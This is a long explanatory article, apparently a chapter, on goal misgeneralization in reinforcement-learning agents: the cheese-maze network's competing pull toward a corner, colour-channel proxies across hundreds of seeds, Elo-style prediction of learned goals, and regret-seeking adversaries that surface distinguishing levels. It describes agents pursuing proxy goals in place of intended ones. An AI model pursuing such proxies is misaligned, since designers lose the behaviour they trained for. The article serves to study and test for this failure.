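Mini and colleagues settled on three features: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the upper right square, and both distances from the cheese to the decision square. Predictions using all three were correct in 82.4 per cent of mazes, which cut the errors from 28.6 to 17.6 per 100 mazes. Each check used about 1,050 mazes, giving a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the 11-point improvement is too large to put down to chance. All three coefficients were negative.

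The 82.4 per cent accuracy is hard to judge because the mouse draws each move at random from the policy's probabilities, so it might reach the cheese on one run and miss it on another in the same maze. Even a perfect description of the policy would therefore make some wrong predictions. One run per maze is not enough to tell how many of the errors are due to chance and how many to something about the maze that the three features leave out.

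### Features that vary together

The features are strongly correlated. When the cheese is many steps from the decision square, it is usually far away in a straight line too, and the correlation between these two distances is 0.886. This makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. It may even give one distance a coefficient with the wrong sign and offset the error with the other coefficient.

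Statisticians measure the problem with the variance inflation factor,

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1-R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. For two features with a correlation of 0.886, $R^2$ is about 0.785 and the factor is about 4.65. Grietzer reports 4.64 and 4.66 in the regression with three features, and treats anything above 4 as a warning. It means that the uncertainty about each of these coefficients is a little more than twice ($\sqrt{4.65}\approx 2.2$) what it would be with unrelated features. In a regression with all six useful features, the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner have factors of about 108, because they measure almost the same thing.

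In the first regression, Turner and colleagues used four features and found that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was far from the corner. They expected the opposite, since such a maze looks less like the training mazes, and admitted that they were confused. When used alone, the feature had the expected sign. In his follow-up, Grietzer found that almost any fourth feature raised the accuracy a little, often with a reversed sign, and that these gains did not add up when he combined the features. He concluded that the fourth feature's effect was a statistical artefact.

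The reversed sign may have a geometric explanation. If the distances from the cheese to the corner and from the cheese to the decision square stay fixed, the decision square is farthest from the corner when the cheese lies on the straight line between them. A larger distance between the decision square and the corner could therefore mean that the way to the cheese also led towards the corner. That would be a real influence on the mouse, but not the one the feature's name suggests.

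To see which features they could trust, the team repeated the regression with all six features on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only the coefficients of the three features they had settled on kept the same sign in every split. Thirteen of the fifteen networks went to cheese outside the corner often enough for a similar analysis, on about 550 mazes each. The coefficients for the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and for the distance from the cheese to the corner were negative in all 13 networks. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

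### Changing one distance at a time

Better statistics can only partly separate the effects of correlated features, but the researchers could also build mazes in which the features weren't correlated. Mini and colleagues compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the upper right square, but with a longer path to the cheese in one of them. The mouse was far less likely to go for the cheese when the path was longer. Grietzer writes that lengthening the path without changing any straight-line distances reliably had this effect.

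The researchers noticed that the distance to the cheese can affect how often the mouse reaches it, even if the mouse pursues it equally strongly. If the mouse had a 2 per cent chance of wandering off for good at every step, it would reach cheese 5 steps away in about 90 per cent of runs, but cheese 20 steps away in only 67 per cent. In the edited mazes, the researchers therefore looked at the probability that the mouse's first move from the decision square would be towards the cheese, which the length of the rest of the path can't affect in this way.

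These maze edits apply the logic of a targeted test to a more specific question, and they are the study's best evidence that path length matters. But the team calls its experience with them non-rigorous and doesn't say how many mazes it edited.

There is less evidence that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters. Mazes that change only this distance are harder to build, and the few edits gave mixed results. Leaving the feature out of the regression lowered the accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs Grietzer found that leaving it out did not lower the accuracy. By comparison, leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered the accuracy to 75.9 per cent.

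The weak result is the one the team had cared about most. For an agent that discounts later rewards, only the number of steps to the cheese should matter, so cheese just behind a wall should not especially attract it if the way around is long. Turner expected such cheese to attract the agent anyway, based on "shard theory", the idea that training gives an agent several drives, each stronger in situations like those where it earned reward. Before the project began, he proposed only one behavioural experiment, which was to test whether straight-line distance mattered after controlling for path length.

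Turner and colleagues included the effect in the summary of their first post. After the follow-up analysis, Turner said he would no longer make it a headline result. But the paper, published later in 2023, again presents it in the main text as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. The more cautious wording, which seems right, appears only in an appendix.

### Replacing activations inside the network

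Mini and colleagues also looked for parts of the network that track the cheese's location. About halfway through its computation, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. By looking at pictures of the channels, the researchers found 11 with high activations at the cheese's location. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved with it.

A channel can track the cheese without having any influence on what the mouse does, so they tested the influence directly:

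1. Run the network on a second maze and record the activations in the 11 channels.
2. Run it on the original maze, but overwrite these 11 channels with the recorded values.
3. Let the network finish its computation and see whether the likeliest action at the decision square has changed.

The test covered 200 mazes. The most likely action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different position in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same position. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the 11 per cent figure would be zero, so they must carry some other information too. The 40 per cent figure need not be near 100, because two cheese positions can lie along the same branch of the maze and require the same move.

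The result was less clear when the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes. For the 11 cheese channels, the average change was 0.88 per cent with the cheese in the same position and 1.26 per cent with the cheese in a random position. For 11 randomly chosen channels, it was 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. Turner had expected a larger contrast. The contrast may be small partly because most squares in a maze are corridors where the mouse has little to decide, so averaging over all squares dilutes any effect at the junctions.

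Still, this is a better way to look inside a network than studying the value estimates in CoinRun, which pointed to the wall even though the agent ran through it. Here the researchers changed the network's internals and saw its choice of action change. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching place in the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Likewise, activations from a maze with the cheese near the corner led the mouse there, while those from a maze with the cheese far from the corner often had no such effect. This fits the strongest feature in the regression.

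Another edit resembles the invisible coin in CoinRun. The researchers recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze, once with the cheese and once without it, and subtracted the difference at every later step. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the upper right. In many mazes it behaved as if there were no cheese, though in a few it didn't. So the attraction to the upper right does not depend on seeing the cheese.

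A reader of the first post asked why channel 55, one of the 11, should count as part of a "motivation" to seek cheese rather than as the network's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that changing where the agent takes the cheese to be is part of redirecting its pursuit of cheese, and that any motivation will look like plain computation when examined closely. The reader has a point, though. The experiments show that the position of the cheese affects the agent's choice, which would also be true of an agent that fully pursued cheese, but they don't show how the network weighs cheese against the corner.

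### One goal, two goals or more

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. If so, an investigator who tried only one position for the cheese could have concluded either that the network seeks the cheese or that it seeks the corner. This affects how many levels a test has to cover.

The regression alone does not establish this. It shows that the outcome depends on the maze, but an agent with a single, more complicated goal could behave the same way. In Grietzer's example, the agent gets some value on every turn for being close to the upper right corner and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. It discounts the future and doesn't know that eating the cheese ends the run. Grietzer doubted that this would fit the data in detail but thought it deserved a fair test.

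A lack of skill may also explain some of the misses. In large training mazes the mouse always had to get to the upper right, so it had less practice in fetching cheese from elsewhere. When a commenter suggested that the network was too weak, the team replied that it got the cheese in nearly every training maze, as did a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer. This shows that the network was large enough for the training task, but not whether it was equally skilled at reaching every part of a large maze.

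Turner and colleagues had expected to find two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, so for a while they dismissed mazes where the mouse went to neither as "exceptions". In their first post, they call this a mistake that they had only recently corrected. They still thought that the network had some kind of corner goal, but no longer thought that its goals were just a combination of the two.

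Ulisse Mini's plots helped correct such mistaken ideas. A video shows the mouse only on the squares it visits. Mini instead computed the policy's action probabilities for every free square and drew an arrow there. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. The plots show where the mouse would go from any square, including places where the arrows lead to neither the cheese nor the corner.

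The regression could not have revealed the mistake, because it records only whether the mouse reached the cheese. A mouse that ran to the corner and a mouse that settled somewhere else both count as "did not reach the cheese". Separating these two outcomes would have taken little extra work and would have shown how many of the misses fitted the corner goal.

### Forecasts made before the results

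Before publishing anything about the network, TurnTrout posted a long questionnaire and invited readers to commit to predictions, so that neither they nor the team could later claim to have known the results all along. He described the training, including the 5 by 5 region, and asked how the mouse would behave and what the team would find inside the network.

One respondent gave probabilities for the effect of each distance with the others held fixed. They can be set against the later analysis:

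| The mouse is more likely to take the cheese... | Forecast | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| the closer the cheese is to the corner, straight line | 90% | Yes, the strongest of the three features |
| the closer the cheese is to the corner, steps | 92% | No, the sign reversed in the joint regression |
| the closer the cheese is to the decision square, steps | 73% | Yes, also in edited mazes |
| the closer the cheese is to the decision square, straight line | 70% | Weak evidence |
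| the closer the decision square is to the corner, straight line | 35% | No reliable effect |

This is a good record for someone who had seen none of the results. The same respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that path length would matter only because longer paths give the agent more chances to go wrong, but the results from the edited mazes are evidence against this.

But the respondent also expected the mouse to do much worse than it did, and would have been surprised if it got cheese in "the other two quadrants" more than 30 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues do not break down their results by quadrant. If those two quadrants held half the cheese and the mouse got 30 per cent of it, plus every piece elsewhere, its overall success rate would be 65 per cent, which is lower than the 71.4 per cent it achieved even without the easy mazes.

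Several respondents predicted that the mouse's behavior would switch at some distance from the cheese. One, who warned that having already talked to the team might have spoiled the exercise, thought the mouse would go to the cheese if it was within about five squares and otherwise to the upper right, and that only straight-line distance would matter. Another expected the mouse to seek the cheese in small mazes and go to the upper right first in very large ones, with a sudden transition between the two. Grietzer instead describes the effect of distance as fairly smooth, and the influence of path length turned out to be better supported than that of straight-line distance. His evidence against a sudden switch is inconclusive, because logistic regression fits a smooth curve to any data.

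Respondents disagreed most about how many goals the network would have. TurnTrout asked them to divide 100 per cent between a single goal that the network plans for, several goals that depend on context, and something weirder than either. Three respondents put 10 per cent on a single goal. They split the rest between context-dependent goals and "something weirder" as 40 and 50, 60 and 30, and 20 and 70 per cent. A fourth put 99 per cent on "something weirder". Only one favoured a single goal, giving it 80 per cent, and this respondent mentions work on another Procgen game and may have answered later than the rest.

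The team judged the 60 per cent forecast for several goals to be the best of these. The forecasts are hard to score with confidence, however, because "something weirder" could also cover a network whose goals are not just the cheese and the corner. Respondents also estimated how likely the team was to *conclude* that the network combined a cheese-seeking part with a corner-seeking part. Some gave figures between 60 and 85 per cent. One refused to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want", which was a fair complaint because the answer depended on the investigators as well as on the network.

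The respondent who gave 60 per cent to several goals also predicted an outcome that none of these options covered. If the cheese was in the lower right or upper left corner, the mouse would wander instead of going to the cheese or the upper right. This respondent was an outsider who had only a description of the training. The team had the videos and at first treated such mazes as exceptions.

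## Colour against shape, and how results differ between training runs

In the corner mazes and in CoinRun, the tests moved an object away from its usual place. Langosco and colleagues also tested colour against shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also placed at random. The agent could follow either the familiar colour or the familiar shape, and position favoured neither.

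The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem in 89 per cent of runs (n = 102), not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 82 to 94 per cent. The researchers do not mention excluding runs in which the gem blocked the way to the red line. An agent seeking lines would run into the gem in those runs too, so the baseline rate for the gem may be above zero.

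In CoinRun, everyone can agree that the agent should have fetched the coin. In the mazes, the training reward doesn't determine what the agent should do, because "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" earn the same reward in every training maze. Langosco and colleagues therefore write that choosing the yellow gem is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines and not gems. The same behaviour is a success if the designers wanted yellow things.

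### What the agent could see

Agents might favour colour over shape because they receive colour directly in the pixels but have to learn to recognise shapes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to test this explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

They started from the original code and noticed a flaw. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, so each square in the largest mazes is two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth. They call the original result "relatively weak" for this reason.

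A rough calculation suggests that the preference for the gem was real all the same. Suppose an agent has no preference. If it sees only one object it goes there, and otherwise it is equally likely to reach either. It would then reach the gem in a share of

$$0.5 + 0.5\,(0.8 - 0.5) = 0.65$$

of the runs. Vanishing lines could therefore raise the gem's share from 50 to 65 per cent, but not to 89. Under the same assumptions, an agent that always preferred the gem would reach it in 80 to 90 per cent of runs, so 89 per cent is close to the strongest preference this test could have detected.

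### A smaller maze and a hundred agents at a time

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then simplified the game. They redrew the objects in pure colours, used only 5 by 5 mazes and removed dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without stepping on the other. This cut the GPU time needed to train an agent from 40 hours to about 40 minutes, so they could train 100 agents for each experiment. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the training levels.

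The researchers tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels and recorded how often it reached one object before the other. They also recorded how many steps it took, to check its skill. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a random one about 96. For a baseline, they had an agent fetch a yellow line in mazes that also held an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore count 80 per cent as a full preference.

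Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, while several had no preference but moved just as competently. When the researchers changed the line from red to green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

Langosco and colleagues reported that their agents behaved consistently across several random seeds. In the new experiment, agents trained with different seeds also behaved mostly alike when tested with a red line, but they differed when tested with a green one. Agents that behave alike on one test can therefore still have learned different rules.

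### Three colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how a computer stores an image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow is red plus green without blue. On a black background, an agent can find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green grid, and either works equally well in training.

| Object on a black background | Red channel | Green channel |
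|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. Similarly, an agent that relies on the red channel cannot detect a green line. The researchers conclude that the apparent preference for colour comes from an arbitrary choice of channel.

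Reliance on the green channel can't fully explain a preference for the green line over the gem, because an agent that relies on that channel can see both. If it prefers the line, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek suppose, it must also be responding to something else, most likely the shape. Some agents that seemed to choose colour over shape may have been unable to see the familiar shape.

The explanation also predicts that red and green lines should give mirror-image results, but they did not in the first experiment. The researchers suspected that the textured backgrounds were responsible, because their colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more alike.

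They also checked whether agents that preferred a green line to a red one also preferred the gem to the red line, as the explanation implies. These agents generally did, but this relationship accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had probably learned something about shape too.

The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralization, because the line is visible in only one colour channel and the agents had no arbitrary choice of which channel to use. But when given a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between them. This result is harder to explain. In other tests, these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, and the researchers wonder whether they mistook them for walls. Some agents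 might have avoided the yellow line for the same reason, since yellow contains green.

### One agent in 512

To look for rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels. They then gave each agent 11 choices between two objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while keeping its skills. Another did worse than a random agent when both objects were lines, each in a single pure colour.

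A search for oddities across 512 agents and so many measurements is bound to find some. The researchers dismiss one agent's circular preferences as almost certainly a statistical artefact. But each agent played 1,000 levels per choice, which puts the standard error below 1.6 percentage points, so sampling noise can't explain a strong preference. How often such a preference arises is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000.

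### Objects with two features

Ramanauskas and Şimşek mostly compared agents that had the same training but different seeds. Brown and Young instead used many different training histories, which they call pipelines, and trained one agent with each.

Their mazes are 8 by 8 grids in which each cell has a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. They discard any maze with a free cell that the agent can't reach, and put the agent and the objects in random free cells. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for every other step. Each cell is 16 by 16 pixels, large enough to show a shape.

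Each goal object is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The researchers first trained one agent on each of these 12 goals. They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each red or black object, which added 96 agents and brought the total to 108. They left out blue second goals because blue, like red, occupies a single colour channel and should give equivalent results.

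The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs, each of which defines one test environment. An agent trained on red crosses might have to choose between a blue cross and a red diamond, which separates the colour and shape that always went together in its training.

### Scoring the choices

Brown and Young summarise each agent's choices with Elo scores, which chess federations use to rate players. Every object gets a score $V$, and the probability that the agent reaches object A rather than object B is

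$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

A competitor with a lead of 100 points is expected to win 64 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 400 points 91 per cent of the time. Running out of time counts as a competitor with a score of zero, so the agent is more likely to end the run with nothing than with an object that has a negative score.

A single score per object can describe an agent's choices only if those choices are consistent. To check this, the researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7 per cent of those remaining pairs. The predictions could have been poor, because nothing in the training reward required an agent to choose consistently between unfamiliar pairs.

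A feature's score is the average over all objects that have it. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence on what else an agent would pursue, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and showed little preference for diamonds.

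These results seem to be the opposite of those from the gem maze, where agents followed colour rather than shape. Object size probably explains part of the difference, because a visible object in the original gem maze was often only one to four coloured pixels, too few to show much shape. The two teams also used different networks. So there is no reason to expect agents in general to prefer one feature over the other.

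### What earlier training leaves behind

An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds. So knowing the last goal an agent was trained on is not enough to list its likely proxies.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage mainly strengthened the preference for that feature. An agent trained first on red diamonds and then on red crosses developed a stronger preference for red, but its preference for crosses stayed far weaker than that of an agent trained only on red crosses. This is probably because an agent that already heads for red objects can earn the reward without attending to the new shape. In some pipelines, performance did not even drop when the goal changed. Reversing the order of the goals could change the result considerably, but the researchers saw no strong order effects when the goals shared no features.

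### Predicting an agent's choices from its training

Brown and Young then tried to predict the choices from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent by 10 numbers instead of the 4.8 million weights in its network. It simulates each stage of training by adjusting these numbers until the goal is attractive enough. In a stage with a single object, the value $v(x)$ of any object $x$ changes as follows when training on goal $g$ runs to completion:

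$$v_{\text{new}}(x) = v_{\text{old}}(x) + \frac{1/\tau - v_{\text{old}}(g)}{s(g,g)}\; s(x,g).$$

Here $s(x,g)$ measures how similar $x$ and $g$ appear to the network, and the goal's final value is $1/\tau$. Other objects gain value in proportion to their similarity to the goal. If the goal is already attractive, the fraction is small and the values change little. This is how the method reproduces the weak interest in crosses after training on red diamonds.

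In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ is

$$\frac{e^{v(a)}}{e^{v(a)}+e^{v(b)}+1},$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither. The similarities, $\tau$ and the starting value come from 57 parameters shared by all agents, which the researchers fitted to the observed choices. They fitted them on a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

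Putting their published parameters into these formulas gives the following predictions for two agents with one stage of training:

| Training goal | Same shape in blue | Same colour, other shape | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 56% | Red diamond: 12% | 32% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 29% | Red cross: 35% | 36% |

These figures are calculated, not measured, but they agree with what the researchers saw in the two agents. The formula also implies that if the agent trained on red diamonds is then trained on red crosses, the second stage changes its values only about half as much as it would change a new agent's.

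### How good the predictions were

The researchers measured the error as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed shares of the three outcomes. A perfect prediction has an error of zero. They also tested simpler versions of the method:

| Prediction method | Error on pipelines left out of the fit | Error on two-stage pipelines after fitting only one-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
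| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives all three outcomes equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The second column of errors is more impressive because the method had seen no agents trained in two stages, yet it still did about twice as well as assigning equal chances. Using only the last stage was clearly worse, which confirms that early training still affects the agent.

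When fitted to all agents, the method also correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of the pairs that were not near-ties. Excluding runs that reached neither object lowers this figure to 79.0 per cent, probably because of pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object. For example, if an agent reached one object in 4 runs out of 100 and the other in 2, the difference is a negligible 2 percentage points across all runs, but the split becomes 67 to 33 per cent when the other 94 runs are excluded.

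Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully describe how the order of the stages affects agents. Ignoring the order hardly increased the model's error, even though order clearly affected agents whose two goals shared a feature. The model's values also explained only about two thirds of the variation in the agents' Elo scores.

Another weakness is that the method adds the values of an object's colour and shape. An agent might want blue crosses without caring much for other blue things or other crosses. The researchers estimated how much error this assumption adds by fitting values directly to each agent's choices. The lowest possible error was 0.125 with one value per feature and 0.092 with one value per object. So some preferences depend on the combination of colour and shape, which increases the number of levels a thorough test must cover.

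### One seed per pipeline

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and argue that the many related pipelines serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. That is reasonable for the averages, because twelve agents with different goals are unlikely to all favour shape by luck. As a check, red and blue should have about equal influence because each occupies one channel, and their fitted strengths are close, at 4.5 and 4.8.

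The evidence is less convincing for single agents. The contrast between red crosses and red diamonds rests on one agent of each kind, though the population averages differ in the same direction. Having one agent per pipeline also makes prediction errors hard to interpret, because a wrong prediction could come from a flaw in the theory or from an unusual training run. Training even two agents per pipeline would show how much agents differ after identical training, and therefore how accurate any prediction from training could be.

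Other experiments suggest that the differences between runs can be large. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports results for agents that had to reach given goals in an 8 by 8 environment. Two agents that differed only in their seed succeeded in 39 and 40 per cent of training runs, but in 67 and 43 per cent of evaluation runs. These figures measure skill, not preference, but the result of a targeted test depends on both.

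Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a similar problem with a language model that had to decide when to speak in a group conversation. They trained it with two rewards, and the difference in how well it decided was no larger than the difference between runs with the same reward. An investigator with one run per reward could easily have mistaken an effect of the random seed for an effect of the reward.

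*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that makes separate runs more alike. Each agent has two critics, and the method makes the agent's actions more random wherever the two disagree, which keeps runs from committing to different habits early on. Across 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by up to a factor of 100 without lowering performance.

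The method measures divergence in situations that the trained agents visit in their usual environment. Two agents that find a yellow line through different colour channels may take identical paths in every training maze, and so count as perfectly consistent, yet they would behave differently when the line turned green. The method would have to pass a test in altered levels before anyone could rely on it to give two runs the same goal.

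### From one agent to the next

However many levels an investigator tests one agent on, that agent is still a sample of one from the training procedure. If training produces agents with a certain proxy goal at a rate $q$, the probability that $k$ independently trained agents all lack it is $(1-q)^k$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that $k$ clean results leave plausible:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

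If no tested agent shows the proxy, the share of training runs that produce it could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as 95 per cent after testing one agent, about 26 per cent after ten, and about 3 per cent after a hundred. This assumes that the test never misses the proxy in an agent that has it. An investigator would need to train and test more than 1,500 agents to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a 1-in-512 behaviour at least once. That is possible in a 5 by 5 maze, where each agent takes 40 minutes, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for the largest AI models.

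Knowing the training history can narrow this down. If most agents from similar pipelines preferred shape, the next one probably will too, and Brown and Young's predictions are much better than chance. Such predictions are least useful when runs split evenly, as they did between red and green lines, or when the concern is a rare exception. An investigator who retrains an agent, even with the same code and levels, therefore has to run the targeted test again on the new one.

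## Letting an adversary choose the levels

All the tests so far began with a guess about which feature of the training levels had misled the agent. That guess is harder to make when the feature is something other than a place or a colour. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on a game called Keys and Chests, in which it moves through a maze, picks up keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens, using up one key per chest. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio.

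In the test mazes, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The detours delayed its reward and so lowered its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

Keys gave no reward by themselves, but in training they were scarce and the chests they opened were plentiful, so collecting keys correlated with reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because it encountered keys more often than rewards.

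An investigator using a targeted test has to think to vary the ratio of keys to chests to find this problem. Doubling both numbers would keep the ratio the same and probably hide the problem. Alternatively, a program can search for levels in which the agent misses a lot of reward, for whatever reason.

### Searching for regret

In the notation used earlier, the regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is

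$$G(\pi;\theta) = B(\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

the best possible return minus the one the policy gets. The proxy reward $\tilde{R}$ does not appear in the formula. If a mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is near zero when the cheese is in the corner and high in most other levels. A program that looks for high regret will therefore end up with those other levels, even if nobody suspected the corner. Researchers call such a program an adversary.

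An adversary that looks for levels with high regret avoids unsolvable ones, because regret is zero in them, but an adversary that looks for low return can collect many. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried using low return in a maze game. In most versions of the experiment, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary collected, compared with 18 per cent of the game's ordinary levels. Agents trained on the collected levels did not even learn to solve ordinary mazes.

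Their study is mainly about training. They had an adversary supply the training levels and asked whether the agents then learned the intended goal. The adversary's search for levels is also a kind of test, because it runs the current agent on new mazes without training it on them and ranks the mazes by regret. After training, the researchers ran targeted tests to find which goal each agent had learned.

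### Three games with a known proxy

The study's mazes are 13 by 13 grids. Each square has a 25 per cent chance of being a wall, and a run lasts at most 128 steps. Each game has two level generators, one for levels that are at least approximately non-distinguishing and one for levels that are mostly distinguishing.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
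|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on one square | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent by mixing the two kinds of level. They also trained some agents without any distinguishing levels and others on distinguishing levels alone.

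In Cheese on a Dish, the run ends when the mouse reaches either object, so it has to choose. The researchers also made the dish more prominent to the network, which receives each maze as a stack of grids of zeros and ones. Six grids mark the dish, but only one marks the cheese. When they used a single grid for the dish, agents were fairly robust whatever the training method. Making the dish more prominent is a legitimate way to compare training methods, but the game then provides little evidence about how often agents learn such a proxy on their own.

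The labels are less exact in Keys and Chests. An agent that hoards keys does about as well as it should in most, but not all, mazes with three keys. In either kind of level, it can open at most three chests.

### Average return and worst-case regret

Ordinary training raises an agent's average return over a fixed mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this training allows the agent to learn a proxy goal if levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare.

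Suppose that all returns lie between 0 and 1, and that distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels. Training is never perfect, so suppose too that it ends with some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. By the theorem, if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best return there by more than $\beta C$, where $C$ is the constant from the definition of a distinguishing level.

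For example, let 1 per cent of the training levels be distinguishing, let $C = 0.8$, and let every level in deployment be distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in 99 per cent of the training levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its losses are

$$\text{training: at most } 0.99\times 0 + 0.01\times 1 = 0.01, \qquad \text{deployment: more than } 1\times 0.8 = 0.8.$$

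Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average could therefore produce this policy. It could also produce a policy that pursues the cheese, since such policies are also within 0.01 of the best, and the theorem does not determine which kind training will find.

Minimising the worst-case regret rules out the proxy-seeking policy from the example. The policy in this theorem receives the whole level as input, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, even if every level is distinguishing. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, its regret is at most 0.01, whereas the proxy-seeking policy has a worst-case regret above 0.8.

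This result holds for every proxy, including those that nobody has thought of. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it assumes that the adversary always finds the worst levels, which is hard to achieve. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the worst, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \eta$. An adversary that could find no distinguishing levels would measure zero regret for the proxy-seeking policy. Then $\eta$ would be above 0.8, and the guarantee would no longer rule out that policy's loss.

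The guarantee also weakens if the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun. Even the best policy may then have to guess where to go, so some regret is unavoidable. Training does not push the agent's regret in other levels below the amount that is unavoidable in the worst levels.

### Why random sampling misses rare levels

Could an investigator simply test the agent on many random levels? If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, the probability that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one is

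$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 10 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the sample would need about 300,000 levels. And a single failure among 10,000 levels lowers the success rate only from 100 to 99.99 per cent, so an investigator who looks at the average would probably overlook it.

A search can do better by keeping the few levels with high regret, instead of averaging them with the rest, and by looking for more like them.

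### How the search programs work

Domain randomization, the ordinary method in this comparison, draws levels from the fixed mix without any search. In each training cycle, the program generates a new batch of levels, runs the agent in them, and trains it on the results.

Prioritized level replay keeps a collection of levels in which the agent did badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the version by Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, which works as follows:

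1. The program starts with an untrained agent and an empty store. In the maze experiments, the store holds 4,096 levels.
2. In each cycle, it decides at random whether to explore or to replay. In the maze experiments, it replays in about one cycle out of three.
3. To explore, it generates new levels, runs the agent in them without training it, and estimates the regret. Levels with high estimates go into the store and push out those with the lowest.
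4. To replay, it draws levels from the store, runs the agent in them, trains it on the results, and updates the estimates.

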